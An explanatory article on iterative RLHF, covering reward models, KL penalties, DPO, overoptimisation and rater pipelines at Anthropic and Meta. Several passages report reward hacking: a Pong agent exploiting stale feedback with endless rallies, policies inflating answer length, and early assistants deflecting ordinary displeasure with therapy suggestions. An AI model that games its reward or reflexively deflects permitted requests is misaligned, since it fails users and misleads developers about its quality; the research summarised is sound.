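# Continuous human feedback in AI training: how human evaluation is built into repeated rounds of development

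## What is a continuous feedback loop, and how does it differ from one-off labelling?

A continuous feedback loop is a way of training an AI model in repeated rounds. In each round, people judge what the current model produces, and developers retrain it on those judgments and release a new version. In one-off labelling, by contrast, a developer collects a fixed set of human judgments before training and never updates it. Both approaches use the same techniques, which researchers tried on video games and simulated robots before applying them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

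### How a model learns from human judgments

A language model starts with pretraining, in which developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but not always usefully. Given a customer's question, it may produce three more questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written, and it begins to reply. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They supplied the example answers and the comparisons used in the next stage, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

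That next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards outputs that score highly. In RLHF the scores have to come from people, but asking people for scores directly works badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful. So the usual unit of feedback is the preference comparison, a judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. (The raters in the 2019 study picked the best of four, which gave more information for each prompt they read.) Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative,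 so a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

People are also far too slow to judge every response. Ziegler and colleagues trained their models on two million responses per run, with at most 60,000 human labels. A second model, called a reward model, therefore learns from the comparisons to predict how people would score a response, and then does the scoring during training.

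The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores 1 higher than B, the chance that a person chooses A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who wins. A gap of 1 is worth about 174 Elo points. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Each comparison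 adds a loss of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, so confident mistakes add the most loss.

The formula greatly simplifies human preferences. For example, it implies that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, argue that real choices break this rule, especially when a developer pools choices from different groups. They also note that reward models of this kind predict the human choice only about 70% of the time. Christiano and colleagues made a smaller change to the formula. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the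 predicted probability of either choice cannot exceed 95%.

With a reward model in hand, training turns to the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, but with a brake. Ziegler and colleagues did not use the bare score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. They used

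$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \left[ \log \pi(y|x) - \log \rho(y|x) \right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\rho$ the model it started from. Averaged over the policy's responses, the difference in brackets is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number $\beta$ sets how much the movement costs. For news summaries they set it at 0.1, so a summary that the trained model gives 20 times as readily as the starting model loses $0.1 \times \log 20$, or 0.3 points.

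The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In one experiment, raters judged only whether a passage sounded happy, so the penalty also had to keep the passage coherent. However, the penalty doesn't rule out any response. The best possible policy under this reward gives each response a probability proportional to $\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. An extra point of score therefore multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

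Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains how DPO rearranges the last formula so that the shift in the policy's own probabilities serves as the score, then fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. DPO takes less compute and is easier to tune. Developers can use it with a single set of comparisons or a new set each round.

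### The two pipelines side by side

Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about refunds, late parcels and broken goods. Its engineers have made version 0 by fine-tuning a model on replies from the shop's support staff.

| Step | One-off labelling | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Version 0 writes two answers to each of several thousand customer questions | The same in the first round; afterwards the latest version answers new questions |
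| Judge | Staff pick the better answer in each pair, once | Staff do this in every round |
| Fit the reward model | Once, on those comparisons | Every round, on old and new comparisons together |
| Train the policy | Once, which gives version 1 | Every round, which gives versions 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| Test and release | Version 1 goes live and the comparisons go into an archive | Each version that passes goes live and supplies the answers for the next round |

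Suppose version 0 is curt. In most of the first comparisons, staff choose between answers based on whether they apologise and explain the refund at all, and version 1 learns to do both nearly every time. One-off labelling ends there. In the loop, staff go on to compare version 1's answers. They now see two courteous answers and reject the one that promises the money in three days when the shop takes ten. The first batch contained hardly any pairs like that, because version 0 hardly ever produced them.

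In the notation of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), one-off labelling and a feedback loop differ only in the policy that generates the responses. Under one-off labelling, every response comes from the starting policy, $\pi_0$, so nothing the reward model learns can change which responses people see. In round $t$ of a loop, the responses come from $\pi_t$, which depends on all the feedback up to round $t-1$. Responses from the version now in training are called on-policy data, and responses from another version or another model are off-policy. Lambert observes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" loosely. They accept data from a recent checkpoint (a saved version of the model at one point in its training) from the same family, while strict reinforcement learning requires data from the very latest state of the policy.

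Loops differ in what they carry over from round to round. Comparisons usually accumulate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the loop as one in which each round adds to the dataset and the reward model trains on everything so far. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta kept 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets in its data throughout its work on Llama 2. The policy may not carry over at all. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the last one. The data improved from round to round, and this improved the reward model. The KL penalty can likewise keep measuring distance from the original starting model, however many rounds have passed.

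### Three things called "online"

Researchers usually call one-off labelling "offline" and the continuous loop "online". *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes offline RLHF as using only comparisons collected beforehand, and online RLHF as able to collect more during training. But "online" has at least two other meanings in the same literature, and only some of the methods called online involve people after the initial labelling.

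Training is sometimes called online whenever the policy learns from responses it has just produced. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the word this way, and contrasts such training with ordinary DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses. By that standard, the shop's one-off pipeline is also online if it uses a reinforcement learning method such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which generates new responses at every step of training. The reward model scores all of these responses, and no person reads them. Iterative DPO can work the same way in larger batches. In the version that *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes, the policy writes thousands of responses per iteration, a reward model picks the preferred ones, and DPO trains the policy on the result. Dong and colleagues also used a model in place of human judges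 in their "online iterative" recipe because, they said, people cost more than open-source projects can afford.

None of this is continuous human feedback, because the policy changes and produces new responses, but all its information about human preferences still comes from the original labels. This distinction also affects how to interpret the evidence. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative methods mostly beat offline ones by a significant margin, but its "iterative" group includes methods that get preference signals from an outside model as well as methods that ask people. Such a result may show that new responses help without showing whether new human judgments do.

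Online RLHF is a continuous feedback loop when people label new outputs in each round. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a round in three steps: fit the reward model to the human comparisons so far, update the policy against it, then sample new pairs from the updated policy and have people judge them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this procedure iterated or online RLHF and describes it as effective but expensive and slow. Bai and colleagues called their own method "iterated online" training, but warned that this was not the conventional use of "online" because they usually trained a new model each time.

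Engineers who run consumer products use "continuous feedback loop" differently, to mean a live system that updates using data from its users. *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, an Interconnects newsletter article from around the time of ChatGPT's launch, describes early examples. ByteDance's recommendation system Monolith kept training on a stream of user actions after release and periodically copied its new parameters to the servers handling user requests. Meta designed its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to improve from what users told it, though nobody outside Meta could tell whether the updates had been switched on.

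A live product uses continuous human feedback when its developer trains it on people's reactions to its current outputs and then releases the retrained version to them. The reaction can be explicit feedback, which people give on purpose, such as a thumbs-down on one of the shop assistant's answers. It can also be implicit feedback, which the developer infers from behaviour, such as a customer reading the answer and still asking for a human agent. Some similar practices don't count. Lambert mentions that some applications show users two responses and use the choice only to compare models, not to train them. The Interconnects article describes a language model project that retrained every couple of months on recent text to keep up with current events, but without anyone judging the model's answers.

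### How often the loop turns

| New judgments reach the model | Who usually judges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Paid raters, before training | The offline runs of Ziegler and colleagues |
| Every few months | Paid raters or users, one batch per major version | The shop, if it gathers new comparisons each quarter |
| Weekly | Paid raters | Anthropic's 2022 assistant, by Bai and colleagues; Meta's Llama 2 |
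| Every few hours | People using the product | The code editor Cursor, about every five hours |

Research systems have gone faster still by running the whole loop within a single training run. In their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues fitted the reward model before training began and refitted it 19 times during training. They kept at least 1,000 questions queued for the raters, and the software paused training whenever the labels fell behind. In slower loops, the supply of labels can limit how often the loop repeats. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data company as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. The loop is weekly only if the buyer can retrain the model and give the new version to the raters before the next batch arrives.

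### From video clips to chatbots

People were training software interactively well before 2017, but mostly on small problems. Some of the methods learned only while a human trainer was giving feedback, so they couldn't be used for tasks that need thousands of hours of practice. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind avoided this limit by running three processes at once. A policy acted in a game or a simulated robot body, people compared pairs of its clips, each one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned from the comparisons and scored everything the people never saw. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, which gave poor results. In the game Pong, one agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any,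 so it played endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a version of GPT-2, and became wary of running all the processes at once. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time they caught a careless rater, some of that rater's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. They recommended collecting a batch of labels, training on it, and then collecting the next batch.

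Large developers adopted roughly the batch approach. By 2022 Anthropic was retraining weekly on new comparisons, and Meta kept a similar schedule for Llama 2 the next year. With DPO, open-source developers could train on comparisons that someone else had already collected, often on the outputs of stronger commercial models, and most did. Dong and colleagues found in 2024 that open projects still largely worked offline. At companies with products, the loop has become a routine part of production. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on Meta's conversational characters, describes reward models that the company retrains as each batch of preferences comes in, with the date of the newest batch in each model's name. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account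 of how the developer collected them.

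## Why do old human judgments mislead a model that has changed?

A reward model learns from human comparisons of responses that one version of the policy wrote. Training then changes the policy, which starts to write responses unlike the ones people judged. Even if those judgments were sound, the reward model scores the new responses less reliably, and training pushes the policy towards responses whose scores are too high.

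### How training finds the errors

In the online shop example, version 0 gave curt answers. The longer answer usually won in the first batch of comparisons because it was the one that explained the refund, so a reward model can predict most of those choices just by favouring length. Nothing in the batch corrects this, since version 0 hardly ever wrote an answer that was too long. Training first lengthens the answers from one sentence to five, which helps customers, and then to fifteen. The staff never compared a fifteen-sentence answer with a five-sentence one, but the reward model scores the longer one higher, so training keeps lengthening the answers.

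A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. On a random sample, these errors would roughly cancel out, but training selects for high scores, so it favours overrated responses along with good ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning, explains that optimisation queries the reward model in regions that the preference data barely constrain.

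The usual accuracy test can easily miss the problem. If the shop tests its reward model on a held-out set from the first batch, the reward model does well because version 0 wrote those answers too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from the research as a whole that high accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee a better policy. It adds that combining several reward models makes them more robust but still leaves blind spots for a policy to exploit.

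The Pong agent that played endless rallies is an early example. Christiano and colleagues had collected all the human comparisons of its play at the start of training, when it still played badly. Those clips showed many lost points and very few won ones, so the reward model probably learned that losing a point is bad but learned little about scoring. An endless rally is close to ideal under such a reward. Having people compare new clips throughout training stopped agents from exploiting such gaps.

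Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a similar problem with text. To study harmful outputs, they had asked raters to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two replies. The comparisons showed what to avoid but included few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Simple deflection therefore scored very well, and training pushed the policy's harmlessness scores to the top of the range found in the data. Some early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

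### Why more of the same labels may not help

It would be convenient if the shop could solve this by labelling ten times as many of version 0's answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why it may not work. They treat the problem as distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it now meets. Let $\theta_0$ be the reward model settings that best predict people's choices between the starting policy's responses, and $\theta_t$ the settings that do so for the current policy's. If $L_t$ is the average prediction loss on the current policy's responses, then by definition

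$$L_t(\theta_0) \geq L_t(\theta_t)$$

More comparisons from the starting policy bring the reward model closer to $\theta_0$, which is the wrong target once the policy has changed. Training may therefore never reach the best policy, even with unlimited labels.

The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent human preferences exactly, so that training sacrifices accuracy on rare responses to improve it on common ones. No developer has a perfectly flexible reward model or unlimited data. Having both would avoid the problem, because a language model gives every possible response some probability and would eventually produce them all.

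Ackermann and colleagues' remedy needs no new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but give each one a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_1|x)\,\pi_t(y_2|x)}{\pi_0(y_1|x)\,\pi_0(y_2|x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi_t$ is the current one, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses to prompt $x$. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate get more weight. In a summarising task, with a large reward model in place of human judges, this weighting raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

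Much of that gain may have come from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training scored 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5% and the full method 71.7%, so the penalty accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The weights themselves differed very little, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to stop them varying wildly. This shrinks a millionfold difference to about 1.4%. Reweighting also can't supply judgments that nobody made, such as the comparisons between two courteous answers that the shop's first batch lacked.

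### The rise and fall of true quality

Overoptimisation is training a model so hard against a reward that the reward score rises while the quality people care about falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers had often seen overoptimisation in models trained on human feedback, but measuring it in detail would have taken a huge number of human labels.

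Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against the small models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. They checked the results with the gold model.

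In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fit well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting policy scores 0, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to 0 at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

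They suggest two kinds of error. The first is noise in the scores. If a score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point above it in true quality. This noise makes true gains smaller than measured gains but never turns them into losses. The second is the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses, which they blame for the downturn that $\beta$ mostly measures.

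This has a direct consequence for feedback loops. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Adding up $k$ steps of length $d/k$ gives

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so the loop gains an extra $\beta d \log k$ by reducing the second kind of error, and does nothing about the first. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the improvement. That is optimistic. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues left both assumptions untested.

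A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall in their experiments. It acted much like stopping training early, and the gold score at any distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. More comparisons did help, but only above about 2,000, since with fewer the reward models barely beat chance.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that drop the separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

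Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 therefore supports about twice the divergence and only 40% more gain. They tested the dependence on $M$ over that same range with a simulated judge of 70 billion parameters. For their smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, against 57.1% for straight-line growth. (Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth is clearly slow.) These severe diminishing returns apply to one-off labelling. The theory assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing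 about the quality of the responses, and in the experiments every pair came from the starting policy. A loop uses earlier labels to decide what people judge next, a case that Aouad and colleagues leave for future work.

Evidence from human raters is less clear but supports the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one while checking it with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy increasingly higher than the other did. When raters compared snapshots of the final policy, it had improved much less than its reward model predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the two evaluations used different kinds of conversations. In the automatic scoring, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other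 models had written, whereas with raters, the models under test had written the earlier replies too. Meta saw overoptimisation in a live product with version 12 of its chat characters, whose reward model scores jumped while user engagement stalled.

### Four batches at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* gives the clearest figures on how reward models become outdated in a real product. Meta trained four successive reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to that point, and tested each on every batch. The table shows how often each model predicted the rater's choice in static comparisons, where raters read an existing conversation and judge the last reply.

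| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Guessing gets 50% right, so these percentages make the drop look smaller than it is. The September model gets 72.5% of September comparisons right, 22.5 points better than guessing. On November's it gets 55.8%, 5.8 points better than guessing, so it has lost nearly three quarters of its advantage. In interactive comparisons, where raters chat with a character and judge each reply as it comes, the same model fell from 60.8% in September to 50.0% in November, the same as guessing.

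The September model lost its accuracy on the very next batch, dated 25 days later, and then stayed at about the same level, so the decline wasn't gradual. It wasn't simply due to a shortage of data either, since adding October's comparisons did nothing for accuracy on November's and slightly lowered it on December's. The reward model could predict each batch only after training on it, and learning the new batches did little or no harm to its accuracy on the old ones.

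The table is strong evidence that old judgments predicted new ones badly, but it is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from changes in the policy. Meta tried to keep its guidelines consistent, but it changed some of the questions it asked raters as new features and faults appeared. The responses came from a pool of models, and some were rewrites, so a new batch didn't come only from the newest policy. Users' requests and raters' standards may also have shifted. Overlap between training and test comparisons could also inflate a model's score on its own batch. Meta kept the two separate when it compared chat models offline, but doesn't say whether it did so here.

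To isolate the effect of using recent prompts, Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with the model trained on recent prompts. The prompts include the character's previous replies, so a model trained on old prompts learns to continue conversations in which an older model wrote those replies.

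However, fresh data from the current model aren't always the best choice, since a weak model's latest responses can all be bad. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that DPO on a model's own responses sometimes failed to improve the model, while DPO on responses from a quite different model could. The paper concludes that distribution shift is not the only factor, and perhaps not the main one, and points to the quality and diversity of the responses.

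### Better responses are harder to compare

A reward model's accuracy can also fall when the human judgments are new. By the end of Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues had comparisons of three kinds of response: those from their initial model, those a reward model had picked as the best of several attempts (usually 16), and those from the policies they retrained each week. Their final reward model learned from all three, but it predicted raters' choices less accurately as the responses improved. On held-out comparisons, it was right 74% of the time for the initial model, 70% for the best-of-several responses, and 67% for the retrained policies.

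Bai and colleagues give several reasons why good responses are harder to rank. Telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more ability than spotting a bad one. Very good answers are also rare in the data: the weekly policies supplied only 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness, against 44,000 and 52,000 from the other two sources. And two good answers tend to be close in quality, which makes raters' choices closer to random and limits the accuracy of even a perfect reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, halving the gap between the true scores from 1 to 0.5 cuts the best possible accuracy from 73% to 62%. So part of the fall from 74% to 67% may not come from flaws in the reward model, and retraining would not reverse that part.

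Each label provides less information in later rounds, but early comparisons can't replace the later ones. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, and thought the cause was a lack of data there. To fill this gap, they collected comparisons from the best current policy.

### New requests, new features and new facts

Old judgments can become outdated even if the policy never changes, because the mix of prompts or people's preferences can change. In the weighting formula of Ackermann and colleagues, the terms for how often each prompt comes up and how likely people are to prefer one given response to another cancel out, so the correction works only if both have stayed the same.

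Users' requests can change after human judgments are collected. If a shop starts selling abroad, customers ask its model about customs charges, which no earlier comparison covers. New features can also create situations that old comparisons don't cover. In releases after the public launch of its AI characters, Meta let them make images, at first only on request. In the next version, the model could add an image without being asked. Comparisons of text replies don't show when users want an image, so Meta collected separate preference data for this.

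Changed facts affect the second term, and they do more damage. Suppose the shop speeds up its refunds from ten days to three. Staff had correctly rejected answers that promised the money in three days, and those comparisons now train the reward model to penalise correct answers. If the shop adds new comparisons but keeps the old ones, the reward model learns from contradictory labels. The shop has to find the outdated comparisons and delete or relabel them. Alternatively, it can include the refund rules in force at the time with every question, old and new, so that the reward model can learn to prefer answers that match the rules instead of a particular number of days.

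## How do developers run the loop with paid raters?

To keep a reward model up to date, a developer needs a steady supply of judgments on the policy's newest outputs, and the most direct way to get them is to pay people. In each round, the developer chooses which versions of the policy to show, gathers prompts, collects judgments, retrains the reward model, retrains the policy, tests the result, and then shows it to the raters again.

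Four projects show how this works in practice. Anthropic's 2022 assistant, Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) are no longer current, but their developers described the procedure in detail. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) even gives the size of every weekly batch of ratings. The most recent project is Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which *CharacterFlywheel* follows through 15 versions.

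| | Anthropic's assistant | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Meta's AI characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January 2024 to April 2025 |
| Pace | Roughly weekly updates for about five weeks | 14 weekly batches, five RLHF versions | Six rounds | 15 versions, about one a month |
| Raters' main task | Chat with the assistant and pick the better of two replies at each turn | Write a prompt, pick the better of two answers, grade the difference | The same, then sometimes improve the winner | Answer questions about replies, rank pairs, rewrite poor replies |
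| Published volume | 22,000 comparisons in the weekly phase | 1,418,091 comparisons | Shares by subject | None in the account of annotation |

### Choosing which versions to show

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so two answers from the newest version can be nearly identical, and a reward model learns very little from a choice between them. Bai and colleagues addressed this by having raters evaluate several versions at once. Some came from different points in the same training run, some from different weeks, and some had been trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers were unsure whether this made the data more varied, but it gave them a running comparison of their models, since the two replies a rater saw could come from different versions.

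Meta deliberately varied the answers that raters compared. For Llama 2, it took the two answers from different variants of the model and also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For Llama 3, it used several models after each round, with different training data and different strengths. One was a coding specialist, which Meta made by branching off the main pretraining run and continuing on a trillion tokens, mostly code. Meta then used it to collect better comparisons on programming questions.

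An answer from a sibling model or last week's version is slightly off-policy, so the reward model learns a little less about what the current policy writes. Developers seem to accept this to get pairs that differ enough to be worth judging.

### Gathering prompts

In Anthropic's projects and Meta's Llama work, raters wrote their own prompts. Anthropic's raters could ask for help with any text-only task, and a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. Meta gave its Llama 2 raters a curriculum that started with fairly simple prompts for the first model and moved on to more complex prompts and new skills as the model improved. To check whether the prompts got harder, Touvron and colleagues had models answer prompts from each batch and scored the answers with a reward model. The scores fell from batch to batch, which suggests that the prompts did get harder.

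Meta continued the practice with Llama 3, making the prompts more complex after each round in areas where the model was weak. Prompts in the Llama 3 comparisons averaged 44.5 tokens, against 31.4 for Llama 2. About 82% of the comparisons were on general English, 7% on coding, 6% on reasoning and tools, and 5% on other languages.

Harder prompts keep the comparisons informative. If the shop's assistant already handles "Where is my parcel?" perfectly, both answers will be fine and the rater's choice between them will be close to random. A question about a gift that arrived late and broken, and that the customer has since given away, is more likely to produce answers that differ in quality.

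Meta collected prompts for its chat characters from two sources. Outside data vendors, Meta's user researchers and its content specialists talked to each new version through an internal interface. Meta also sampled conversations from the public product, which produced millions, too many to label. It filtered out private and unsafe material, used a small model to group similar prompts, and dropped near-duplicates. It then capped each character at 3% of the conversations and required at least 10% of the samples to be opening turns, because first impressions matter so much in a chat product. The cap keeps a few popular characters from dominating what raters see, but both rules make the sample differ somewhat from real use.

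### Collecting comparisons and rewrites

At the start of the Llama 2 project, raters wrote example answers. Touvron and colleagues then examined 180 examples and were surprised to find that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the raters'. They stopped collecting written examples at 27,540 and shifted the raters' effort to comparing the model's answers.

Each Llama 2 rater wrote a prompt, read two answers, picked one, and graded it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta's final helpfulness reward model predicted the raters' choices more accurately when their preference was stronger. Its accuracy fell from 80.7% for "significantly better" to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better", and close to chance, at 54.7%, for "negligibly better/unsure".

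Developers have treated the weak preferences differently:

- Anthropic threw out comparisons with the weakest grade and gave all the others equal weight.
- For Llama 2, Meta used the grades in training the reward model.
- For Llama 3, Meta kept only the pairs that raters had marked as better or significantly better.

Over Llama 2's 14 batches, the share of preferences that raters marked as negligible or unsure rose sharply and the share marked as strong fell, because raters were increasingly choosing between two good answers. A developer that follows the Llama 3 rule of discarding close pairs can therefore expect to pay for more unused judgments as its model improves.

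Meta gave some raters separate instructions for safety. These raters wrote prompts that might provoke a dangerous answer, chose the better of two answers, and recorded which were safe. Meta excluded pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In the remaining pairs, only the preferred answer was safe in 18%, both were safe in 47%, and neither was safe in 35%, so in that last group even the preferred answer was one Meta would not want its model to give.

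Comparisons only rank what the models wrote, but raters can also improve an answer by rewriting it. Llama 3 raters sometimes edited the winning answer or told the model how to improve it. This gave three answers in a known order (edited, chosen, rejected), so one prompt produced three ordered pairs instead of one. Raters working on Meta's characters also rewrote poor replies, following guidelines.

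Raters on the characters project made the widest range of judgments. In both the static comparisons and the live chats that *CharacterFlywheel* describes, they saw the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest reply or replies. Two of the written questions stayed the same throughout: whether the character had refused a harmless request, and whether the reply was a stock phrase that kept appearing elsewhere.

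In a separate set of live chats, raters tested whether characters stayed in character. They challenged the characters mildly, tagged any reply that broke the character's instructions, and wrote a better one if both replies failed. An AI judge found violations in 26.6% of replies from version 2 and 5.8% from version 8. Many other things changed between those versions, so the figures don't show how much the raters' rewrites contributed.

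Before training, Meta also removed pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis. This guards against the bias towards long answers in the shop example.

### How many judgments, from how many people

In its weekly phase, Anthropic collected 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks. That is some 4,400 a week, or only about 1,100 conversations a week at four comparisons each. When Bai and colleagues decided which workers to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. They chose workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, which was easy to judge by reading them, and did not filter by whether the workers' choices agreed with their own. They kept in touch with the selected workers through Slack and email. When workers pointed out that one kind of model, which wrote many replies and showed only the best, was slow to respond, Anthropic raised their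 pay to compensate.

Llama 2's first batch had 5,561 comparisons, a similar scale to Anthropic's. The fourteenth had 249,356, about 57 times Anthropic's weekly figure. Meta kept adding raters, and they got faster with practice. The average example also grew from 547 tokens to 1,008, so the amount of reading increased more than the number of comparisons.

This rapid growth also helped by giving recent judgments a lot of weight without anyone having to delete the old ones. Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all its own helpfulness comparisons, old and new, but 45% of all the comparisons it collected came from the last three weeks. The shop, with the same few staff every month, would not get this effect automatically.

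### Retraining the reward model

Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. A detailed answer to a dangerous request is helpful but unsafe, and a single model would have to learn which matters more. During policy training, the reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the answer scored below 0.15 for safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

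Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would begin with the same knowledge. If a reward model lacks facts that the chat model has learned, it may reward made-up claims that are stated confidently.

The grades entered through a margin in the loss. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss was

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

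where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $m$ grows with the strength of the preference. In the milder of two versions that Meta tried, $m$ was 1 for significantly better, 2/3 for better, 1/3 for slightly better and 0 for negligibly better. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other. With no margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1 it is 0.69, the same as if the two scores had been equal, so training keeps pushing them apart.

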